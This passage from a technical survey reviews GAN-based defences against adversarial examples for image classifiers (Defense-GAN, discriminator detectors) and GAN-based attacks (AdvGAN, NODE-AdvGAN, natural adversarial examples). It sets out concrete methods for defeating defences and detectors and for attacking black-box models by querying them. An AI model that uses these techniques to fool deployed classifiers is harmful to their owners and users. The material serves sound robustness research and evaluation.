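|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

More steps always help on clean images, because the reconstruction keeps getting closer to the input. On an attacked image, the search fits x + δ, since the defender doesn't have the original x. Early steps probably settle the main strokes of the digit, and later ones fit finer detail, which includes part of the perturbation. Accuracy on attacked images therefore peaks and then falls by 2.5 points between 400 and 1,600 steps. Stopping early filters out some of the perturbation, but the best stopping point depends on the attack, which the defender hasn't seen.

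Restarts matter because the error has many local minima. A search that starts from a latent vector for a 3 can get stuck on a 3 even when the input is an 8. With a single start, the defence mislabels almost 30% of clean digits. Extra starts can run in parallel, so they add little time.

### An attacker who knows more does worse

Under a white-box fast gradient attack with a budget of 0.3, Defense-GAN raised the MNIST accuracy of model A, one of the paper's classifiers, from 21.7% to 98.8%. Adversarial training on the same kind of attack reached 65.1%. MagNet, an earlier defence that cleans images with autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their input), reached 19.1%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, Defense-GAN raised accuracy from 14.1% to 98.9%. Samangouei and colleagues also tested it on classifying CelebA portraits by gender, where it raised accuracy under Carlini–Wagner from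 4.6% to 82.1%.

These white-box attackers had full knowledge of the defence, including its random starting points. They computed gradients by writing out the whole search as one long network. A comparison with the results for black-box attackers, who used a substitute model, gives good reason to doubt the white-box results. All figures are accuracies of model A under the fast gradient attack at 0.3.

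| Dataset and defence | White-box | Black-box, first substitute | Black-box, second substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 21.7% | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| MNIST, Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 10.2% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | 87.9% | 58.6% | 47.9% |

Without a defence, the white-box attack is much stronger than the black-box attack, as expected. With Defense-GAN it is weaker, for all four classifiers on both datasets. As with PixelDefend, this is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Accuracy under the white-box attack is high mostly because the attacker can't get useful gradients through 200 search steps. Samangouei and colleagues interpreted this difficulty as robustness. They concluded that a longer search protects better, because model A kept 94.7% accuracy with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200.

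The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%, even though its perturbations could be any size. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points to this as another warning sign.

The black-box results are more informative, and they are unimpressive on Fashion-MNIST. With 400 steps and another classifier, accuracy fell from 88.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 74.9% at 0.2 and 51.3% at 0.3. On MNIST it fell only from 98.6% to 93.1% over the same range. Samangouei and colleagues note that people also find the clothes hard to recognise at 0.3, so some of these images are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense.

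### Reconstruction error as a test

The error that remains after the search can also be used to detect attacks, because clean images should lie closer than attacked ones to the images the generator can produce. Samangouei and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with black-box fast gradient attacks. Detection worked well at large perturbation budgets when the search used many steps and restarts. The number of restarts mattered a great deal because a search that gets stuck leaves a large error even on a clean image.

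At small budgets, the detector missed many attacks unless it also flagged many clean images. This is probably because a small perturbation adds too little to the squared error to stand out from the ordinary variation between clean images, some of which the generator reproduces badly. Changing each of the 784 pixels by ε adds at most 784·ε², which is 70.6 at a budget of 0.3 but only 7.8 at 0.1. The detector is therefore weakest against the perturbations that people are least likely to notice.

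An attacker who knows about the test can use one of the generator's own outputs as the adversarial image, which works better than just keeping the perturbation small. A perfect search reproduces that image exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero. Real photographs and handwritten digits almost never have an error that low. Uesato and colleagues had fooled PixelDefend's detector in much the same way.

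### Adversarial examples among the generator's outputs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for such images directly. They started from the latent vector whose output was closest to a test digit x, and then minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets the balance. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack had succeeded on every digit. The average ℓ2 perturbation was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier without a defence. Even a perfect projection would therefore have given 0% robust accuracy and only forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes.

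The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random latent vectors and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it rarely returns exactly the image it received. The adversarial images lay only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and a small displacement was often enough to move them back. To attack the actual system, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA, which runs the search as usual but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. This left an accuracy of 55% at a maximum ℓ2 perturbation of about 4.0. (A change of 0.3 to every pixel, which the original tests allowed, has an ℓ2 size of 8.4.)

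Defense-GAN was protected in this test by its failure to find the perfect projection it was designed to find. This is a poor basis for a defence, because a better optimiser or a longer search brings the system closer to that projection, which has no robustness. A better generator doesn't help either, because it can produce more of the natural-looking images that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who knows roughly how far the search misses its target can also allow for the error in advance.

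Carlini presented the remaining 55% as an open challenge in a 2018 talk, and Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met it in a 2019 revision of their paper. Their attack solves

maximise over z the average over τ of M(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0

Here M is the margin by which the classifier prefers a wrong label, τ is random Gaussian noise, and σ is the size of the displacement to allow for. Each step averages over 100 noise patterns. The classifier mislabels the resulting image and most images near it, so it no longer matters much exactly where the search ends.

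This attack reduced accuracy to 3% under the search settings of the 2018 re-test, which used 20,000 steps and 20 starts. Under the original settings of 200 steps and 10 starts, the reconstructions vary more from run to run. Jalal and colleagues tried several larger values of σ for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%. Against an attacker who expected it, the less accurate search added at most about two percentage points of accuracy. Both figures are for real test digits perturbed within the same budget as the 55%, so they can be compared with it directly.

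APE-GAN, another GAN-based cleaner from 2017, avoids Defense-GAN's search by training the generator to remove perturbations in a single pass. But it is easier to attack, because an attacker can differentiate through it. Jalal and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had already broken both APE-GAN and MagNet.

### Dependence on the quality of the GAN

Samangouei and colleagues warn that GANs are still difficult to train and that a badly trained one hurts performance on both clean and attacked images. Missing modes cause the most obvious errors. If a generator never learned to draw a 7 with a bar through its stem, the search returns the closest digit it can draw, which may be a plain 7 or a 2. If such gaps change the class of 5% of clean images, accuracy is five points lower even without an attack. The detector doesn't solve the problem, because poor reconstruction also makes these clean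 images look adversarial.

The Fashion-MNIST results show that the generator was imperfect even on small greyscale pictures. In theory, it should make no difference whether the classifier trains on originals or on reconstructions. But with 200 steps, accuracy on clean images was 83.7% when the classifier trained on originals and 91.5% when it trained on reconstructions. The classifier could evidently learn to compensate for some of the generator's flaws. With 1,600 steps, accuracy after training on reconstructions reached 96.4%, which is odd because none of the paper's four main classifiers exceeded 93.5% on the original images. These numbers may not be fully reliable.

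The Defense-GAN paper did not claim robustness on CIFAR-10, so the 2018 re-test evaluated the method on MNIST. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, using a basic convolutional GAN without tricks to stabilise training. Accuracy under five attacks was between 35% and 47%, compared with 78% for the classifier on clean images. These figures are optimistic because the attacks ignored the cleaning step. In the 2018 re-test, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

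Their own version, which they call Cowboy, also uses the discriminator during the search. It minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z))

where σ now sets how much a close match counts relative to a realistic image. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 43% and 56%, again without an adaptive attack. On Fashion-MNIST, cleaning could be worse than doing nothing. Under the mildest of the five attacks, the classifier labelled 50% of the images correctly as they were and 34% after Cowboy had rebuilt them.

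Santhanam and Grnarova also repeated the cleaning on images of house numbers at different stages of GAN training. Accuracy generally rose as the GAN improved, but it fluctuated, which they attribute to unstable training. A defender would have to decide when to stop training without knowing which checkpoint will clean future attacks best.

### Training the classifier on generated pairs

Jalal and colleagues went on to use a generator to train a more robust classifier. Suppose that every relevant image lies within a distance η of something the generator can produce. If x and its adversarial version x′ are at most ε apart, then by the triangle inequality there are latent vectors z and z′ with

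‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

An attacker can therefore search for pairs of generated images that are this close but get very different labels, instead of searching around each training image. This search has far fewer dimensions than a search over pixels, and it isn't tied to the training set. A classifier that gives similar labels to both images in every pair this close should also be robust near real images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the resulting minimax problem to the one behind adversarial training with PGD.

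Jalal and colleagues alternated five epochs of ordinary adversarial training with one update on 50 such pairs, and repeated this about ten times. Their generator for MNIST was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN. The table shows robust accuracy on test digits under PGD with 40 steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that had the previous best result at the smaller budget.

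| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

All three classifiers trained with a budget of 1.5. When the budget grows by two thirds, the third loses only one point while the others lose 14 and 22, which is suspicious. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists a larger budget that barely helps the attacker among the signs that an attack isn't working properly. Running PGD for 100 steps changed little, but a test without gradients would have been more convincing.

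This approach needs a good generator as much as Defense-GAN does. With a poor one, η has to be large, so the pairs can be far apart and the classifier may learn to ignore real differences between classes. Jalal and colleagues also found that too many generated pairs can make the classifier overfit to the generator's flaws, until it does no better than guessing on real digits. On CelebA, they showed only that their own attack became less effective, as the share of valid pairs that got different gender labels fell from 57% before training to 22% afterwards.

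*GanDef* (2019) trains the classifier in a minimax game against a discriminator and needs no generator to rebuild images at test time. The paper calls the loss of accuracy on original images an unsolved problem and expresses hope that more sophisticated GANs will reduce it.

### Discriminators as detectors

A trained GAN also includes a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. Computing this score takes a single pass through one network, with no search. Theory gives little reason to expect the score to detect adversarial examples, though, because an ideal discriminator outputs ½ for real and generated images alike. For an image that neither source produces, such as an adversarial example off the data manifold, the formula for the ideal discriminator becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Training never includes such images, so the discriminator's output on them depends on how the network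 extrapolates.

Santhanam and Grnarova nevertheless found that an unmodified discriminator gave adversarial images lower scores than real ones on four datasets and under five attacks. Images from more damaging attacks tended to score lower. The effect appeared early in training, long before the generator produced good images. This makes sense if a partly trained discriminator can still distinguish real images from poor ones, which it could no longer do at the ideal solution. They also assume in their argument that the discriminator scores real images close to 1.

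Santhanam and Grnarova report distributions of scores rather than detection rates, and on CIFAR-10 some real images also scored low. They suggest the average score of known adversarial examples as one possible threshold. If those scores are spread evenly around their average, the detector would miss about half of the adversarial examples. They also aimed every attack at the classifier alone, although an attacker could differentiate through the discriminator just as easily.

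Other results are less favourable. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that ordinary discriminators often fail to detect adversarial perturbations, and that the perturbations hardly change the reconstruction error. Its own detector uses a GAN that takes the class as an input to check whether the image is plausible for the class the classifier chose. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) trained a discriminator against a generator that altered photographs of faces. The discriminator gave both altered and unaltered photographs a score of about 0.5, which is what the theory predicts for the ideal solution, but a discriminator that has learned nothing would give the same score.

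A more direct approach is to train the detector on adversarial examples. A fixed collection of them isn't enough, since an attacker can look for others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tailored attacks to ten early detectors, some of them trained this way. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, therefore renewed the attack throughout training. They use one detector h_k for each class k and minimise

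E over other classes [ max over δ within the budget of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E over class k [ L(h_k(x), 1) ]

The detector for class k learns to accept natural images of that class and to reject images of other classes, however PGD has altered them. PGD acts like a GAN's generator, because it tries to produce images that the detector accepts. With no limit on the changes, PGD could turn other images into perfect members of class k, and the detector would end up outputting ½, like an ideal discriminator. The perturbation budget prevents this, so the detector can still tell the classes apart.

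Yin and colleagues combined the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative version has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the two detectors they examined individually had areas under the ROC curve of about 0.92 and 0.95, which hardly changed when the attack ran for 500 steps instead of 40. Images that fooled the generative version often showed visible features of the wrong class, which suggests that the detectors had learned something about how each class looks.

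Tramèr and colleagues included this defence in their 2020 re-test and at first expected it to hold, because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". The one weakness was the objective of the original adaptive attack. To pass the integrated version, an image only has to fool the detector for the label that the classifier chose. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors, but that score could belong to a class other than the one the classifier chose, so the attack wasted part of its budget. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time. It first made the classifier choose that class, then raised the score of the class's detector. It ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result.

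At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Doubling the steps and adding ten random restarts lowered robust accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients and doubt that a better attack would reduce accuracy much further. Training therefore seems to have given the detectors some real robustness, but even the better version was less robust than a single classifier with ordinary adversarial training.

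## AdvGAN, a network trained to output adversarial perturbations

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack run a new search for every image. An attacker can instead train a generator once and then use it to turn any image into an adversarial example in a single pass. AdvGAN (2018) trains such a generator as part of a GAN, whose discriminator pushes the altered images to look realistic. Other researchers have used GANs to produce malware variants that detectors misclassify.

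### Adversarial transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained such generators without a discriminator. For a target class t, their network g minimises

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

where L₂ measures distance, f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and r copies this list but gives t the highest value. The weight β sets the price of changing the image. The second term asks for more than a wrong label. If the classifier ranks an image as 3, then 8, then 5, a generator that aims for 7 should make it answer 7, then 3, 8 and 5. Keeping the rest of the order should keep the changes small.

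The attack's success rate depended heavily on β. With one network on MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. The loss doesn't set a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so part of the increase comes from larger perturbations.

The generators also worked much less well on classifiers they had not trained against. One generator fooled the classifier it had trained against 82.5% of the time, but fooled four others only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. The rate was only 15.7% on one of those four, even though it had the same architecture as the training classifier and differed only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on the two remaining classifiers from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

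### The three terms of AdvGAN's loss

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added the discriminator. Their generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) goes to both the discriminator D and the classifier f, and the generator minimises

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β are weights.

- L_adv measures how far the classifier is from answering with the target class t. In the experiments it is the Carlini–Wagner margin, max(max over i ≠ t of f_i − f_t, 0), where f_i is the score for class i. It reaches zero as soon as t has the highest score.
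- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] is the usual GAN objective, with altered images in place of generated ones. The real images come from the original class, which should keep an altered 3 looking like a 3.
- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)] penalises a perturbation only for the part of its ℓ2 length that exceeds c.

An ordinary size penalty always falls as the perturbation shrinks. With the hinge and c = 3, perturbations of length 1 and length 3 receive the same penalty, so the generator can use lengths up to 3 to fool the classifier without increasing the penalty. All the attacks in the comparison also had to stay within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10.

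Xiao and colleagues tested the terms separately on MNIST. A plain size penalty gave a success rate of 86.2%, the hinge penalty 91.1%, and the full loss 98.3%. The last increase is surprising because the discriminator restricts the generator, which shouldn't make a classifier easier to fool. The discriminator may help training, or the weights may have suited the full loss better than the reduced ones.

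The attacker needs the classifier's gradients while the generator trains but not afterwards, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". It describes an attacker with temporary access. An attacker who can keep a copy of the classifier could just as well run PGD on it.

### Copying a black-box model during training

An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can train a local copy of the model and attack that. In static distillation, the attacker sends ordinary images to the target, trains the copy to reproduce its output probabilities, and then trains AdvGAN against the finished copy. The copy agrees with the target on natural images but hasn't been trained to do so on altered ones, so the generator may learn to exploit errors that only the copy makes.

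Dynamic distillation updates the copy along with the generator:

1. Train the generator and discriminator for a while against the current copy.
2. Send the newly altered images to the target and record its outputs.
3. Train the copy on these outputs as well as on those for the original images, and return to step 1.

Whenever the generator finds an error that the target doesn't share, the next round of queries corrects the copy. The difference in success rate is large:

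| Target | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The local copy had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why a static copy was good enough against C. Updating the copy matters most when the attacker has guessed the wrong architecture.

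Xiao and colleagues' claim that their attack doesn't depend on transferability is generous, because the generator still trains on one network and attacks another. The attack also requires a target that answers repeated queries with probabilities, not just labels, and an owner who doesn't notice the stream of altered images.

### Speed and realism

A trained AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. The fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds, and a Carlini–Wagner-style optimisation attack took over three hours. The AdvGAN figure excludes the time spent training the generator.

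The three-hour figure overstates AdvGAN's usual advantage, because few attackers need the slowest method. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds for 10,000 images, while the repeated sign method took 17.1 seconds. If training the generator took an hour, AdvGAN would save time only after about 2.1 million images.

To test realism, Xiao and colleagues altered 100 photographs and got Inception to give every one a randomly chosen wrong label. Fifty crowdworkers then saw pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and picked the more realistic one. They chose the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 decisions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

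However, the budget in this study was only 0.01, or about 2.5 colour levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Perturbations that small are hard to notice whatever method makes them. The study didn't compare the method with another, such as PGD, at the same budget, so we can't tell whether the discriminator contributed anything.

### Results against adversarially trained classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on classifiers defended by three kinds of adversarial training. The first uses the single-step fast gradient sign method, the second (ensemble adversarial training) adds examples computed on other networks, and the third uses the multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues. They assumed the attacker didn't know about the defense, so they trained the generator against an ordinary classifier and tested its images on a defended one with the same architecture.

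AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 29.5%. The table shows two of the five networks.

| Network | Adversarial training | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model B | Single-step | 6.0% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, model B | Ensemble | 2.7% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, model B | Repeated | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Single-step | 13.1% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
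| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Ensemble | 10.0% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Repeated | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |

AdvGAN does better than the other attacks in every case except one, where the single-step method does better by 2.4 points, but the attacks mostly failed. These comparisons measure how well examples transfer from an undefended network to a defended one. They don't show how well an attacker would do by training the generator against the defence.

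The last row is odd because the repeated kind is usually the strongest of the three, but here it looks the weakest under all three attacks. A likely reason is that it reduces accuracy on clean images more than the others do, as it did in Song and colleagues' tests. If any wrong label counts as a success, some of the 29.5% are mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack.

In black-box attacks on the same defences, AdvGAN led the fast gradient sign method by only 1.3 to 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, even though AdvGAN could query the undefended ResNet and the other method worked from a different network.

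AdvGAN came first in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy", according to the paper's abstract. This figure is the accuracy that the attacked model kept, so the black-box attack succeeded on 7.24% of the digits.

The semi-white-box result from the same challenge is more impressive. Here the generator trained against the defended model, a robust network that Mądry and colleagues published. The model kept 88.93% accuracy under AdvGAN, compared with 91.69% under Carlini–Wagner and 93.66% under PGD. A generator can evidently find some adversarial examples that these two attacks miss, although PGD with more steps and restarts might narrow the gap.

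### AdvGAN++ and NODE-AdvGAN

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) gave the generator a random vector and the features from the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the original image, and had it output a whole image instead of a perturbation. They reasoned that these features are easier to disturb than pixels. The attack's success rate against undefended classifiers rose slightly, from 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 97.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. But the attacker now has to run part of the classifier on every image, which loses the main convenience of AdvGAN.

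The gains against adversarial training look much larger, up to 29 points, but they are hard to trust. Mangla and colleagues give no numerical perturbation budget, so their images may contain larger changes. Their table also appears to have AdvGAN's figures for ensemble and repeated adversarial training the wrong way round. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with repeated adversarial training, they compare their 32.3% with 14.3% for AdvGAN, but Xiao and colleagues reported 29.5%. If only the AdvGAN column is wrong, the improvement there shrinks from 18 points to three.

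Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, kept AdvGAN's losses and made the generator work more like an iterative attack. A small network F specifies how the image should change at each moment,

dv/dt = F(v, t), with v(0) = x

and the value of v at the end is the adversarial image. In practice the generator takes five small steps with the same network. PGD computes the direction of each step from the classifier's gradient, while F has learned its directions in advance.

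The 2025 version of the paper compares the white-box success rates of these generators and iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, at an equal budget of 15/255 and counting any wrong label as a success. The Nesterov variant of the repeated sign method adds momentum and computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 54.3% | 56.0% | 39.9% |
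| Repeated sign method | 90.5% | 91.8% | 69.1% |
| Nesterov variant | 90.3% | 97.5% | 72.7% |
| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 86.9% | 74.7% |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 89.4% | 87.1% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their models improve on all gradient-based methods across attack scenarios, but in their ResNet34 column the Nesterov variant beats NODE-AdvGAN by eight points.

The iterative attacks also look too weak. At about half this budget, Song and colleagues' repeated sign method had reduced an undefended ResNet to 0% accuracy, so a success rate of 69% on an undefended DenseNet is suspiciously low. The gap between the repeated sign method and NODE-AdvGAN is wider when the attacker wants a specific wrong label, with success rates of 14.5% and 96.9% respectively. Xie and colleagues suggest that random cropping during the classifier's training disrupts the gradients, but poorly chosen attack settings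 would produce the same pattern. A longer run or a different loss could have helped rule that out.

### Instability when the goal is a small perturbation

AdvGAN has all the training problems of an ordinary GAN, and its three loss terms also conflict. A generator that outputs zero perturbation satisfies two of them perfectly, because the hinge penalty is zero and the discriminator can't tell identical images apart. Only L_adv penalizes this solution. The generator hardly attacks at all if L_adv has too little weight, and it makes crude, visible changes if L_adv has too much.

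Xie and colleagues tried five values from 0.0001 to 1 for each of the weights α and β, and scored the results by averaging the success rate and an image similarity score. Putting more relative weight on fooling the classifier raised the success rate, but too little weight on the other two terms degraded the images and lowered the average. They chose 0.01 for both α and β. An attacker who cares more about stealth would score the settings differently and pick other weights.

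In *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Yu, Song and Lu (2019) train a generator that builds both the image and its perturbation from random numbers. They found that training could become quite unstable when they forced the perturbation to be too small, so they used a size term with a lower bound on the average change. The complete loss adds three terms to the GAN objective, with weights of 0.5, 50 and 0.4. Such weights come from trial and error, and nothing suggests they would suit another dataset.

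Results can also vary widely between target classes. In Xie and colleagues' tests, AdvGAN was trained against a DenseNet and then used to attack a ResNet18. Its images fooled the ResNet18 92.5% of the time when the target class was "deer" and 9.2% when it was "frog". NODE-AdvGAN reached 94.1% for "frog", so the class isn't unusually hard to target. A poor training run may explain AdvGAN's low result, but confirming this would require repeated runs from different random starts.

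In mode collapse, the generator repeats one perturbation across images. One of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet networks learned to add "approximately the same perturbation to all images", a ghostly piece of a football in the same corner. This caused the classifier to label some photographs "soccer ball" but didn't change its labels for others. The success rate alone doesn't reveal this failure, since a single pattern can fool a classifier on many images. A discriminator should discourage the repetition because a recurring pattern is easy to recognise, but only if L_GAN has enough weight.

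Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN with the least-squares GAN loss because they expected it to be more stable, although they write the objective with logarithms in the paper. They also credit the hinge penalty with stabilising the training.

### Transfer to unseen models

Dynamic distillation requires querying the target. An attacker who can't do that has to hope that examples made for a surrogate, a stand-in model, will transfer. AdvGAN isn't designed for transfer. Its margin loss falls to zero once the surrogate gives the wrong label, so training does little to push images far beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may be elsewhere.

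Xie and colleagues made a simple improvement by clipping the perturbation to 10/255 while the generator trains and relaxing the limit to 15/255 for the attack. With VGG16 as the surrogate, this raised NODE-AdvGAN's success on a DenseNet121 from 40.6% to 65.9%. Without the tighter training limit, both generators did worse than the repeated sign method with momentum, which reached 52.0%. However, Xie and colleagues chose the limit based on success against three networks that also appear in the final transfer results, so some of the gain may come from tuning to those networks.

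Other generators are trained for transfer from the start. *NAT* (2025) traces their development from a generator that maximises the classifier's ordinary loss, to one that uses a relativistic loss, to a group that pushes the altered image's features in the surrogate's inner layers away from those of the original. Different networks probably share more in their intermediate features than in their exact decision boundaries, so damage to the features should transfer better. *NAT* criticises iterative attacks because they require a lot of computation and have limited transfer between very different architectures.

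The second criticism no longer holds for the best iterative attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested over a hundred attacks under common settings, with a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs. The default surrogate was a ResNet-50. The average in the table covers 13 models, including the surrogate and five defences. ViT is a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the surrogate's.

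| Attack | Type | Average success | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign method | Iterative | 27.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum (MI-FGSM) | Iterative | 38.3% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 52.2% | 18.1% | 41.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | Iterative | 52.7% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| Cross Domain Attack | Generator | 69.6% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 53.5% | 41.1% |
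| MEF | Iterative | 77.5% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | Iterative | 91.2% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

GE-AdvGAN builds on AdvGAN by modifying the gradients used to train the generator. LTP is one of the generators that separate features. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby points. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high all around the image, so that small differences between models matter less. OPS combines random image transformations with random perturbations.

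A generator will therefore look very strong if a paper compares it only with the repeated sign method or MI-FGSM. LTP has almost twice the average success of MI-FGSM, but OPS beats LTP by 16 points overall and by 37 on the transformer. Wang and colleagues criticize this kind of comparison throughout the field. Several newer gradient attacks, for example, do worse than VMI-FGSM.

Most attacks score close to 40% in the last column, whether they transfer well or badly. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so much of that 40% is probably the model's ordinary error on clean photographs. Only MEF and OPS clearly rise above it in the table. It is also unclear whether the ResNet-50 was GE-AdvGAN's surrogate, because GE-AdvGAN fooled it only 68% of the time but fooled VGG-16 90% of the time.

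Generators are still faster, because an attack such as OPS has to compute many gradients for each image, while a generator such as LTP needs one pass through a trained network.

### Generators within adversarial training

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples for every batch, so a fast generator seems well suited to it. In the scheme Baluja and Fischer proposed, the trainer fits several generators to a saved version of the classifier, each with its own target class, and replaces part of every batch with their images. The trainer uses only images that fool the current classifier and stay close to the originals. When a generator stops succeeding, the trainer replaces it with a new one for another class. Baluja and Fischer hoped that the variety of images would make the classifier robust to more than one attack.

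They didn't test the scheme. Xiao and colleagues called AdvGAN a promising candidate for improving adversarial training but didn't test that either. In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues listed a game between a classifier and a transformation network as future research. Xie and colleagues also left training on their examples to future work. After eight years, this line of papers offers no evidence that perturbation generators have improved adversarial training.

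There are good reasons to doubt that they would. With a generator G_φ in place of PGD, the problem becomes

min over θ, max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + G_φ(x), y) ]

where φ stands for the generator's parameters. The attacker now chooses one set of parameters for all images, instead of the worst perturbation for each image separately. If the generator respects the budget, then for any classifier

max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + G_φ(x), y) ] ≤ E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

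so a generator can at best match an ideal attack on each image. PGD isn't ideal either, and AdvGAN did beat it on the MNIST challenge. But a generator that falls well short of the worst case, or repeats one pattern, may leave the classifier robust to that generator and little else. Song and colleagues' ResNet had the same problem after single-step adversarial training.

The saving in computation is also smaller than the attack times suggest, because the classifier changes with every update and the generator has to keep training to keep up. The two networks can then cycle without converging, as in a GAN. Wiyatno and colleagues add that the classifier would have to learn from each new generator while staying robust to the earlier ones. PGD has no parameters to train and computes each perturbation afresh against the current classifier.

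## Searching a generator's inputs for natural-looking adversarial examples

AdvGAN adds a perturbation to a real image. An attacker can also search an ordinary trained generator for a latent vector whose image the classifier mislabels. The resulting image is entirely new and might differ from a real one in the thickness of a stroke or the width of a tower. No perturbation budget limits the difference, and only a person can confirm the image's true label.

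### The nearest latent vector that changes the answer

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial examples that a classifier might plausibly meet in use. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled data, and then a second network, the inverter I, that maps an input back to a latent vector. The inverter minimises

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[d(z, I(G(z)))]

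where d is a measure of difference. The first term asks that a real input come back nearly unchanged after passing through the inverter and the generator. The second asks the same of a latent vector that passes through them in the opposite order. For an input x, the adversarial example is G(z*), where

z* = arg min over z of ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

For images, the search works as follows:

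1. Compute the latent vector I(x).
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors close to it, generate an image from each, and ask the classifier for a label.
3. If every label equals f(x), widen the search range by 0.01 and draw again.
4. Otherwise, keep the vector closest to I(x) among those that changed the label.

A variant that starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it is about four times as fast. Neither version needs gradients, so the method also works on random forests, which combine decision trees, and on commercial services that return only an answer.

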